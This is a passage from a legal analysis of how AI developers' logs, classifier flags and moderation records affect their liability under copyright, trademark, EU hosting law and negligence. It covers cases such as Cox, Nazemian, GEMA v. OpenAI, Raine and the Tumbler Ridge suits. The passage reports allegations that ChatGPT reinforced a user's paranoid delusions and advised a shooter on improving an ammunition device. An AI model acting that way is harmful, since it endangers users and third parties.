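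NVIDIA (2026) argued that the plaintiffs alleged only that it knew what its general toolkit could do and failed to stop customers from using it to get The Pile, a theory *Cox* had rejected. Judge Jon Tigar considered the scripts on their own and allowed the claim to proceed.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), Tigar also found inducement plausible. NVIDIA had argued that the plaintiffs needed to allege some advertising or promotion, but he treated advertising as only one example of an inducing act and said that writing and distributing code that fetched the copyrighted files could be another. He thought the plaintiffs had adequately alleged knowledge because NVIDIA had trained its own models on The Pile before giving customers the means to get the dataset. A company's own use of a work can therefore be better evidence of what it knew about that work than any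 record of its customers' activity.

*Nazemian* leaves open how small a part of a product a copyright owner may single out. If a judge looked only at a single prompt, such as a request for the lyrics to "Paper Harbor," every chatbot would be tailored to infringement. A sensible limit would be to count only a part that the company built and offered for a distinct purpose. The chatbot's general ability to repeat text would not qualify, but a "sing-along" button that printed the full lyrics of current hits might.

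*Eight Mile Style v. Meta*, decided in 2026, involved features with lawful uses. Two companies that own or manage 243 songs, many recorded by Eminem, sued over tools on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that let users add songs to posts and reuse sound from other people's videos. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains that the judge held that encouraging people to use features with substantial lawful uses is different from encouraging infringement. The ruling is consistent with Tigar's because both judges looked at particular features. The results differ because Meta's tools had lawful uses, while the authors alleged that NVIDIA's scripts had none.

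The music companies in *Eight Mile Style* also lost because they had not plausibly alleged that any user infringed their songs through these tools. Meta's records might have identified such users, but a plaintiff does not normally get a company's records until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The music publishers' first complaint against Anthropic failed for a similar reason.

### Counting lawful uses

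Logs can also help a developer defend a feature by providing stronger evidence than the companies had in *Grokster*. Grokster and StreamCast relied on written statements, some of them secondhand, from people who approved of file sharing. Richard Prelinger, a film archivist, had welcomed the sharing of his films through software like Grokster's, but under questioning he told the studios' lawyers, "I have no understanding of Grokster." Justice Ginsburg called such evidence mostly anecdotal and thought it could not justify ending the case in the companies' favor.

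A developer can use logs to estimate how much of a feature's use is lawful. Suppose people use the sing-along button 50,000 times a day, and the developer checks a random sample of 1,000 uses. In 100 of them, the song is an old hymn, the user's own composition or a work the user has a license for. The lawful share is then about 10 percent, give or take two points, or roughly 5,000 uses a day. Checking the sample would be the hard part, because the log may not show who wrote the song or what the user has permission to do.

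It is unsettled whether 10 percent lawful use counts as substantial. In the plaintiffs' own survey in *Grokster*, about 10 percent of the available files might have been lawful to share. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, compared this to *Sony*, where about 9 percent of home taping was of programs whose owners had no objection. He thought there was enough support for the Ninth Circuit's finding of substantial lawful use. Justice Ginsburg, also writing for three, answered that a large number of lawful copies could still be insignificant beside the total. The Court did not resolve the disagreement, and did not need to in *Cox* because internet access plainly has lawful uses.

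The word "capable" in the *Sony* test supports Breyer's side, because it makes the current percentage of lawful use matter less than what people could reasonably come to use the product for. Logs record only what users have done so far, so a developer whose logs show very little lawful use of a new feature might still win if it could explain why more was likely.

### Vicarious infringement and control

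Vicarious infringement depends on control and profit, not knowledge or intent. The music publishers dropped this claim against Anthropic, but the studios have kept it against Midjourney as a fallback, in case a court decides that subscribers, not Midjourney, make the infringing images.

In their complaint, Disney and Universal say Midjourney could keep their works out of its training data and control what subscribers ask for, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks film and television law. Midjourney says it has tens of millions of users, cannot actively police them, and relies on notices from copyright owners (Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*).

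Moderation records directly test that defense. A log of closed accounts shows that the company has the right to exclude users and exercises it. Anthropic, with 11.4 million bans in six months, would find this hard to deny. But the ability to close accounts doesn't prove the ability to recognize infringement. Napster could expel any user, and the Ninth Circuit still limited Napster's duty to what it could find in its index of file names. Similarly, a developer's use of classifiers to detect malware and self-harm doesn't show that it can recognize a song.

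A record of refusals based on protected characters would show that ability. Warner's allegation about the video block is therefore stronger evidence of control than of intent. To assess control, the court would need to know only that the block had existed and how well it worked, both of which the log of refused jobs could show, whereas intent would depend on why Midjourney removed the block.

According to Mogin Law's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*, Disney and Universal also allege that Midjourney already restricts other kinds of content. This is weaker evidence than the refused videos, which involved the studios' own characters. A nudity filter can apply one standard to every image, but a copyright filter needs a list of thousands of characters and a way to handle licensed users.

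To be vicariously liable, a developer must also be able to control its users, not just its own tools. In *Nazemian*, Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. They had alleged only that NVIDIA controlled its scripts, and nothing suggested that it could stop customers from getting or using The Pile. The publisher of an open-weight model is in much the same position once others have downloaded it. A company that runs its own chatbot is closer to Napster, which could block a user's access.

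### Profit from the infringement

*Eight Mile Style* and *Nazemian* suggest that profit from infringement may be harder to establish than the ability to stop it. The judge in *Eight Mile Style* accepted that Meta could stop or limit infringement, but still dismissed the claim. Meta's income from advertising, sponsored posts and subscriptions might have come from many sources, and the plaintiffs had not plausibly connected it to their songs. Tigar found a similar gap in *Nazemian*, since nothing suggested that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

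Midjourney's prices help the studios to some extent. When Warner sued, subscriptions cost $10 to $120 a month. The cheapest included 3.3 hours of fast processing, enough for about 200 images, and subscribers could buy more at $4 an hour. A video took about eight minutes of processing, so an extra one cost roughly 53 cents. A subscriber who had used up the allowance therefore paid Midjourney for each additional Superman video, whereas Cox earned the same fee whatever its customers downloaded. But Midjourney's more expensive plans also included unlimited slower processing, and it earned nothing extra from videos made that way.

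The studios also argue that their characters attract subscribers, and logs could help test this. Midjourney's records should show how many new subscribers asked for a studio's character on their first day. The temporary block might also have created a natural experiment. If subscribers who were refused a Batman video were more likely to cancel than other subscribers, and the gap closed after the block ended, that would be good evidence that the characters were a draw. It would not be conclusive, because people who want Batman videos may differ from other subscribers in ways that also affect how long they stay.

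The same records could defeat a smaller owner's claim. At 10 million conversations a day, the 400 requests for "Paper Harbor" are about one in every 775,000 conversations in March. Few customers can have signed up for that song. Its publisher would have a stronger argument if it joined other publishers in claiming that people value the chatbot as a source of lyrics in general. Under the reasoning in *Eight Mile Style*, though, each owner might still have to link its own songs to the developer's revenue.

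### The developer's own copying

Most of the suits against AI developers now concentrate on direct infringement, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. Logs can still establish that the system produced a copy and help to show who chose the work. Warner says that Midjourney produced images of Superman, Batman and the Flash from the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle," which names no character. If ordinary users' logs contained many such cases, Midjourney would struggle to argue that its subscribers did the copying.

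The studios' own tests cannot show how common such cases are. In June 2026 a federal court in Los Angeles ruled that Disney did not have to hand over prompts that had not produced the material in its complaint (*Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026)). Without those prompts, Midjourney cannot calculate how often the studios' testers succeeded. Midjourney's own logs would be better evidence even if it had them, because its customers were not trying to support a lawsuit.

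Knowledge matters again when a jury sets damages. Under *Erickson Productions v. Kast*, reckless disregard is enough for willfulness, so willfulness is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that the Ninth Circuit had required for contributory infringement. An unread queue of flags is probably not actual knowledge. But if managers know that nine in ten flags are correct and have no one check them, a jury could reasonably find them reckless.

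A possible license is also less of an obstacle here, because the license that matters is the developer's own, and its staff can usually find out whether it has one. The developer can still argue that it believed its copying was fair use. If that belief was reasonable, it would weigh heavily against willfulness, no matter how many conversations its staff had read.

Training records can matter as well as usage logs. PayAuthors reports that on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a full copy of the images and videos used to train its main models, with captions and other data about them. A named person must swear that nothing is missing and can be questioned under oath. Captions that name Superman would help prove what Midjourney copied, but they would be weaker evidence of what anyone there knew unless a person had written or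 read them.

In *Cox*, the Court left open a question about willfulness when a company knows about its customers' infringement. When an AI developer is accused of making the copies itself, the relevant knowledge is about its own conduct, so lower courts can keep applying their existing willfulness test to direct infringement.

### How much the logs could be worth

A copyright owner can choose statutory damages, which a court or jury sets within a range for each work instead of calculating the owner's loss. The table applies the ranges to 500 songs, about the number in the music publishers' first suit against Anthropic.

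| Award | One song | 500 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $750 | $375,000 |
| Maximum if not willful | $30,000 | $15 million |
| Maximum if willful | $150,000 | $75 million |

A jury has wide discretion between these limits. At the *Cox* jury's rate per work, damages for 500 songs would come to almost $50 million.

Statutory damages are set per work, so the number of times a chatbot printed a song does not multiply the award. If a log showed that the chatbot had printed "Paper Harbor" 10,000 times, the maximum for that song would still be $150,000, although the jury could treat the number as a reason to award close to that amount. A log showing one copy of each of 500 songs could support an award of up to 500 times that maximum.

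Willfulness can also differ from song to song. If the publishers proved infringement of all 500 songs, but the records showed that Anthropic's staff had noticed and ignored copying of only 40, a jury could award at most $150,000 for each of those 40 and $30,000 for each of the other 460, or $19.8 million in total. To reach $75 million, the publishers would need evidence that all 500 infringements were willful. A message in which an executive dismissed the lyrics problem as a whole might be enough. A reviewer's note about one conversation would add at most $120,000.

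## Where does knowledge of misuse still create liability outside US copyright?

In *Cox*, the Supreme Court interpreted only the Copyright Act. Trademark owners, European copyright owners and people injured by a company's users rely on other laws. Under some of those laws, a company can still be liable because it knew what a user was doing and kept serving them. Courts applying these laws also consider how specific the knowledge was, but what the knowledge must be specific about varies by law.

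### Supplying a known counterfeiter

A trademark is a name, logo or design that buyers use to recognize who made a product. A person infringes it by using the same or a similar mark in a way likely to confuse buyers. Suppose a man fills bottles with cheap perfume and uses an image generator to make labels with a famous brand's logo. He is the direct infringer, and the generator's developer has helped him.

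The Supreme Court set out the trademark rule for helpers in *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982). Ives sold a drug called Cyclospasmol in colored capsules. After its patent expired, other companies sold generic versions in the same colors, and some pharmacists dispensed these under Ives's brand name. Ives sued the generic manufacturers for what the pharmacists had done. The Court said that a manufacturer is responsible if it intentionally induces someone to infringe a trademark, or if it continues to supply someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing. The trial judge had found that the generic manufacturers did neither, and the Court held that the appeals court was wrong to override that finding.

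According to *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026), most contributory trademark cases depend on the "continues to supply" rule, which, like the *Napster* test, rests on knowledge and a failure to stop. The paper traces the rule to a 1946 case in which Coca-Cola sued a rival because bars were serving the rival's cola to customers who had ordered Coke. The judge held that a supplier does not have to stop selling to buyers merely because they might cheat.

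*Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) applied the rule to an online marketplace. The jeweler Tiffany bought test items on eBay and judged nearly three quarters of them to be counterfeit. The trial judge doubted its method but accepted that a significant share of the Tiffany silver on the site was fake. eBay removed the listings that Tiffany reported, but Tiffany wanted it to do more, such as refusing any listing of five or more Tiffany items. The Second Circuit ruled for eBay on this claim. It held that a service must know which particular listings infringe or will infringe, and that knowing counterfeits are common on its site is not enough. It added that a service can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding that knowledge.

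Tiffany could find suspicious listings because they were public. The owner of the perfume brand can't see conversations with an image generator, and it may find the fake bottles without learning whose software made the labels. The developer's specific knowledge would therefore usually have to come from its own records. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation could learn which account made the labels, which logo they copied and perhaps that the man planned to sell the bottles. If the developer then kept serving him, it would probably be liable under *Inwood*, whereas under *Cox* it would not be liable for continuing to serve the user who obtained "Paper Harbor". The 1998 Act's safe harbors would not protect the developer in the perfume case, because they do not cover trademark claims.

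Some courts require less than *Tiffany* does. Several have held flea markets and landlords liable because they knew that counterfeiting was widespread on their premises and did little about it. In *Luxottica v. Airport Mini Mall* (2019), Luxottica told a mall's owners that tenants might be selling fakes, but didn't name the tenants. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought a jury could reasonably expect the owners to inspect 130 booths. That reasoning is hard to apply to a service with 10 million conversations a day, although a classifier can do some of the inspecting.

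The Tenth Circuit took a different approach in *1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com* (2013). Lens.com paid independent websites to send it customers, and one of them had used a competitor's trademark in its advertisements. The court held that Lens.com didn't need to know which website was responsible if it could stop the practice without affecting lawful conduct. The developer of an image generator could likewise block a logo without knowing who was asking for it. But the block would also stop the brand's own designers and journalists illustrating an article about counterfeits, so the developer could argue that it can't stop the misuse without affecting lawful conduct.

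### Whether Cox extends to trademarks

Bernstein and colleagues think *Cox* should make courts reconsider trademark's rule. Judges derived secondary liability in both trademark and copyright from the same common law, and policing users is about as burdensome whichever right they infringe. The Court described trademark's rule as narrower than copyright's in a footnote to *Sony*, but since *Cox* it has been the wider one. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* also describes trademark's rule as separate, older and potentially broader.

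In *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026), the Supreme Court, citing *Cox*, unanimously held that inducing patent infringement requires affirmative steps. But patent law already had a statute on inducement, and lower courts in trademark cases must follow *Inwood* until the Court overrules it.

Courts have barely addressed the question. Bernstein and colleagues give only one example, *Pepaj v. Barcode*, in which a federal judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed a trademark claim against a commercial landlord in July 2026. The judge found it unnecessary to decide whether the claim had to meet the *Cox* standard, because the plaintiffs had not come close to alleging that the landlord encouraged infringement.

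Judges could narrow *Inwood*. The *Sony* footnote restated its rule as covering a supplier who "knew" that a particular merchant was mislabeling goods, and left out "reason to know." That reading would put the flea market cases in doubt. The developer that had read the perfume seller's conversation would still be liable, because it actually knew about him.

### Hosting in the European Union

The European Union has protected hosts since 2000 with a rule much like section 512(c). The leading case on what a host has to know is *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered two German suits over material that users had uploaded. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-storage company Cyando over medical textbooks.

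The judges held that a host loses its protection only if it knows of specific illegal acts by its users, or of facts that make them apparent. Knowing in general that some users post protected works is not enough. A copyright owner's notice gives the host this knowledge if the host can see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. This partly answers how certain a company must be that a copy is unlawful, which American courts had left open.

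General awareness mattered more to the other issue in the case, whether a platform itself infringes copyright when its users share protected works. The judges held that it can if it knows, or should know, that users generally post illegal copies but does not install the measures a reasonably diligent operator would use. A platform that infringes in this way also loses the host's protection, though general knowledge of illegal copies is not enough by itself to remove it. A 2019 copyright directive now sets a stricter rule for large content-sharing platforms such as YouTube, making them responsible unless they try to obtain licenses and block works that owners have identified.

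Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all hosts since February 2024, keeps the older protection. A host is not liable for what a user stores if it does not actually know that the material is illegal, or if it removes the material quickly once it knows. For damages claims, the first condition also requires that the host was unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 16 requires hosts to accept reports of illegal material, and a report gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could identify the illegality from it without detailed legal examination. Article 8 forbids authorities to impose a general duty to monitor.

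If a European company hosted the website where the user posted "Paper Harbor," the publisher could send the company the page's address, and the company would have to act or lose its protection from liability. The chatbot's developer is less likely to have that protection, because Article 6, like section 512(c), covers only what a user provides.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had printed substantial parts of their lyrics in reply to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the answers. *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (Hitz, 2026) summarizes the rule as making operators liable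 when simple prompts produce full lyrics.

The judges also found that the song lyrics were stored in OpenAI's models. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* explains that they compared the models to "lossy" compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some detail, because the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. They looked at what the models could reproduce without the filters OpenAI had added to ChatGPT. A filter might therefore stop an infringing answer, but the infringement they found inside the model would remain.

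On this view the developer is a direct infringer, and GEMA did not have to show that OpenAI knew of any user or conversation. Under German law, a copyright owner can get an injunction without proving fault, and damages require only intent or negligence. According to TechnoLlama, a technology law blog, the judges granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later. Copyright owners in Germany use such disclosure to calculate what they are owed, so an AI developer's records can affect how much it pays even when they don't affect whether it is liable.

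Knowledge could matter again after an injunction. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the judges made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement, even though it can't easily remove training data from a finished model. A German court can fine a company for each culpable breach of an injunction. Logs showing that OpenAI's staff had found a way around a lyrics filter and not fixed it would be strong evidence that a breach was culpable.

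The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists *GEMA v. OpenAI* as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Clifford Chance criticizes the judgment for not clearly distinguishing between liability for training a model, for using it and for its answers, and hopes the appeal will do so.

Also in November 2025, the English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a suit over an image generator. It found that the model did not store its training images, and the evidence did not show that it had memorized any particular work. Getty's claim under an English rule against dealing in an article known to be an infringing copy failed because the model was not a copy, so the company's knowledge did not matter. The two decisions differ at least partly because GEMA could show the lyrics appearing in outputs and Getty had no comparable evidence.

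### Foreseeable harm and the duty of care

When a chatbot user dies by suicide or kills someone else, the usual claim is negligence. The plaintiff must show that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the harm. A company can be liable for a danger it should have recognized without actually knowing about it, so logged warnings can matter even if nobody read them.

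The hardest question is often whether the defendant had a duty. American courts do not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but they make exceptions when the defendant helped to create the danger or has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom he did not name but who was easy to identify. He killed her, and California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

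Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court refused to extend that duty. A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighborhood, and within a day he did. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A developer that reads a user's violent fantasies may likewise have no duty to warn anyone if they identify no victim. But it might still have a duty to call the police, who do not need a victim's name to investigate.

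When California judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty, they also consider whether the harm was foreseeable. They ask whether the defendant's kind of conduct is likely enough to cause that kind of harm, not whether the defendant could have predicted this injury to this person. Statistics therefore matter more here than in copyright. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't identify any of them, but it makes it very hard to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable.

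If there is a duty, the next issue is what reasonable care would have involved. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm without it, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose one flagged account in 10,000 belongs to someone who will kill a person, staff review would prevent half of those deaths, and a court values a life at $10 million. Each review avoids an expected loss of 1/20,000 × $10 million, or $500. If a review costs $50, skipping it is careless by Hand's test, even though 9,999 flags in 10,000 are false alarms. The same flags would be far too weak to prove knowledge of an infringement.

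Calling the police about every flagged account would send officers to 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. The visits would invade people's privacy and sometimes put them at risk. Developers therefore have a much weaker excuse for not reading serious flags than for not reporting them. The hard cases are those in which someone read the conversation and had to judge how dangerous the user was.

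### Flags in a suicide case

Edelson, the law firm that filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025, describes it in its page *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* as the first major wrongful death suit against the company. The firm represents the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own classifier. It alleges that the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week to more than twenty. According to Edelson, no meaningful intervention followed.

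Several flags on one account can result from the same mistake, but a classifier that wrongly flags a novel or a school essay is unlikely to do so hundreds of times, at a rising rate, over several months. The questions of ownership and licensing that complicate copyright flags also did not arise here, and the user was both the account holder and the person in danger.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had long-standing risk factors for suicide, and that he had broken its terms by using the service without a parent's consent and getting around its safeguards. The first two points bear on whether ChatGPT caused his death. The point about safeguards is a weaker answer to the flags because, if the complaint is right, the classifier kept recognizing what his messages were about.

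### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning," according to a complaint quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

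Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the same complaint, a safety team reviewed the conversations and urged managers to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose to close the account instead. OpenAI agrees that it banned her and considered telling the police. It said the matter had not met its "higher threshold" for doing so, according to MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since told the town he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

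Victims and their families filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. The claims are negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition (Edelson, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs joined later (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected a staff recommendation to notify law enforcement (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). By then OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

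If the allegations are true, OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, concluded that they were dangerous and recommended a particular step. A jury would not have to accept the company's own threshold as the measure of reasonable care. But OpenAI could reply that it was not her therapist and that, as in *Thompson*, she had not threatened an identifiable person. The plaintiffs also have to show that a report would probably have made a difference, and OpenAI could argue that nobody can know what the police would have done with one eight months before the attack.

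The plaintiffs can avoid some of these difficulties by blaming the chatbot's answers rather than the company's silence, because a defendant that adds to a danger owes a duty of care even without a special relationship. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes *Mother Jones* articles reporting that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and later advised her on how to improve it. If that is accurate, the logs would be evidence of what OpenAI's product contributed as well as what its staff knew.

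OpenAI first asked the court, in September, to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits so that courts in British Columbia could hear them, arguing that they raised issues of local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, apart from narrow redactions such as advice on weapons and explosives. She described ChatGPT's responses to a user who had presented herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue." She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law for electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT, but she did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

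In another suit, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be much harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had reviewed and banned the account involved.

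Product liability may depend less on what the developer knew about any one user. A plaintiff can argue that the chatbot's design was defective, or that the developer did not warn of a risk it knew about or could have discovered. Flags from thousands of other conversations could show that the developer knew of the risk, even if it had never noticed the user who was harmed. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product" under product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, over the death of a 14-year-old boy, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design.

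### General knowledge of terrorists

Aiding and abetting requires much more than negligence, as the Supreme Court showed in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for the Islamic State. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance." The family said the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money, but had failed to remove the group.

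The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas, who later wrote the majority opinion in *Cox*, held that a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The companies had treated the Islamic State like their billions of other users, and their recommendation software had matched its videos to viewers as it did any other content. The family didn't allege that the gunman had used the services to plan the attack. Thomas also found no duty requiring the companies to remove such users, though he accepted that one might exist in other situations.

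He left room for liability without knowledge of the exact crime. He drew on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman had kept the books for her partner's burglary business for years. She was liable when he killed a homeowner during a burglary she hadn't known about, because her deep involvement made up for her limited knowledge. Conversely, the less a company has done to help, the more it must know to be liable.

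The aiding and abetting claims over Tumbler Ridge are stronger than the family's claims in *Taamneh* because OpenAI had identified a particular user and its chatbot allegedly wrote advice for her. But closing her account is hard to describe as helping her succeed, and OpenAI says it did not know she had returned after that. Negligence fits these facts better because the plaintiffs do not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to help her. *Taamneh* also interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so it does not control a negligence claim under California or British Columbia law.

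### A listing, a work or a person

The table shows how far a flagged conversation that an employee has read would go toward establishing liability under each law.

| Law | What the company has to know about | Would the reviewed conversation be enough? | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trademark | A particular seller or listing | Yes, if it shows that the user is counterfeiting | Stop supplying that user |
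| EU hosting | Particular illegal material that a user stored | Yes for an uploaded file, if the illegality is plain; the chatbot's own answers probably have no protection | Remove the material quickly |
| German copyright, under the Munich ruling | Nothing, for an injunction | Not needed | Stop the system from reproducing the work |
| Aiding and abetting, under *Taamneh* | The wrong it is helping with | Not without culpable help | Stop helping |
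| Negligence | A kind of harm, and sometimes a person at risk | Often, if the company owed a duty | Take reasonable care, which may include warning someone |

A company can block a work or delete a listing without knowing who the infringer is. A danger to a person involves someone who may cause the harm and someone who may suffer it, and a log may identify only one of them. In *Raine*, they were the same person. In another of Edelson's cases, a Connecticut man allegedly killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, which according to the complaint included suspicions of her. At Tumbler Ridge, the flagged account pointed to the future attacker but, as far as the reports show, not to her victims.

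Closing the account also has different effects in trademark and negligence cases. Under trademark law, it ends the developer's part in making counterfeit labels, which is all that *Inwood* requires of a supplier. But it does not make a violent person less dangerous, and the developer may no longer be able to see what that person is planning. If the company read the conversation before banning the user, the ban may be the plaintiffs' best evidence in a negligence case that the company understood the danger.

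## Can a developer lower its risk by looking less or keeping fewer logs?

Suppose two developers run identical chatbots, and 1,000 users of each infringe copyright by obtaining song lyrics. The first developer's staff read 100 of these conversations, confirm the infringements, and act on all but 10. The second developer reads nothing. Under the actual-knowledge standard that the Ninth Circuit used before *Cox*, the first developer could be liable for contributing to those 10 infringements and the second for none, although only the first tried to stop any.

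Studying misuse creates evidence that a developer knew about it, and a developer can avoid creating that evidence by not looking. Under *Napster*, though, reading the other 90 conversations did the first developer no harm, because it acted on them. The old rule discouraged developers from looking only when they might find more infringement than they were prepared to deal with. This incentive was weaker in New York, where a judge could hold the second developer liable for many more than 10 infringements if a careful company would have investigated.

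Defamation law once gave online services the same incentive to look less. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe, an online service that did not review what people posted on its forums, and compared it to a library or a bookstore. Four years later a New York state judge held that a rival service, Prodigy, was responsible as the publisher of a defamatory posting, largely because Prodigy moderated its bulletin boards. Congress reversed that result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. But Section 230 doesn't apply to intellectual property claims, so the incentive remained in copyright law.

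### What Cox changed

Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, the first developer could read all 1,000 conversations and act on none of them without becoming a contributory infringer, as long as it had not encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) argues that liability for other people's wrongs discourages companies from providing useful services. Monitoring for misuse is one such service, and *Cox* reduced the legal risk of providing it.

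A developer may now also benefit from acting on the misuse it finds, since Justice Thomas counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in Cox's favor. The benefit is modest and would matter most to a developer with ambiguous marketing, because a record of blocked requests and closed accounts would make it easier to read its advertisements as innocent.

Direct infringement requires no knowledge, so ignorance is a poor defense to it. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before release and finds 100 songs that it prints word for word. The developer blocks 90 and releases the chatbot with the other 10 still available. If users obtain those 10 songs and a court treats the developer as the infringer, it could owe up to $1.5 million, because its infringement was willful. A developer that skipped the test would have released the chatbot with all 100 songs available. It could owe up to $3 million even if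 the court thought its ignorance innocent, and up to $15 million if the court thought it reckless.

More generally, if a test finds *N* songs and the developer leaves *k* of them unblocked, its maximum exposure is lower than that of an innocent developer that never tested when

150,000 × *k* < 30,000 × *N*

or when *k* is less than a fifth of *N*. A developer that looks for problems and then fixes few of them can still end up worse off than one that never looked. These figures cover only the chatbot's answers, because blocking a song doesn't undo any copying that took place in training.

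### Aimster's encryption

*In re Aimster* (2003), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, involved a company that had arranged not to know what its users were sharing. Aimster's software let people swap files through instant-messaging services and encrypted the exchanges. When record companies sued, Aimster argued that it could not know which songs its users were copying because it could not read their files.

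Judge Richard Posner rejected this argument. He treated willful blindness as knowledge and wrote that a company can't gain immunity by using encryption to avoid learning what its service is used for. Aimster also lost the safe harbors of the 1998 Act, because it had made the required policy against repeat infringers impossible to enforce by showing users how to encrypt their files.

Posner recognized that encryption protects privacy, and he said that the provider of an encrypted messaging service is not a contributory infringer merely because some customers use it to infringe. But Aimster had done much more than offer encryption. Its online tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples of file sharing, and members of "Club Aimster," which cost $4.95 a month, could download the most popular songs with a single click. Aimster also had no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully.

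In the same opinion, Posner wrote that the Ninth Circuit was wrong to suggest in *Napster* that actual knowledge of specific infringing uses is enough for liability. The Supreme Court took much the same view 23 years later in *Cox*. Aimster would probably still lose today, but for a different reason, which is that its tutorial and club promoted infringement. Its encryption would be supporting evidence that it intended to promote infringement.

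A developer that never builds a classifier for song lyrics looks more like the phone carriers in *Luvdarts*, who were at most indifferent, than like Aimster. Agreeing not to store a hospital's conversations is also easy to defend, since the hospital has its own reasons for confidentiality. Switching off a working lyrics classifier because its reports might help a plaintiff would be much harder to defend. In the trademark cases, where willful blindness still substitutes for knowledge, doing so could be enough to make a developer liable.

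### Deleting logs after a suit is likely

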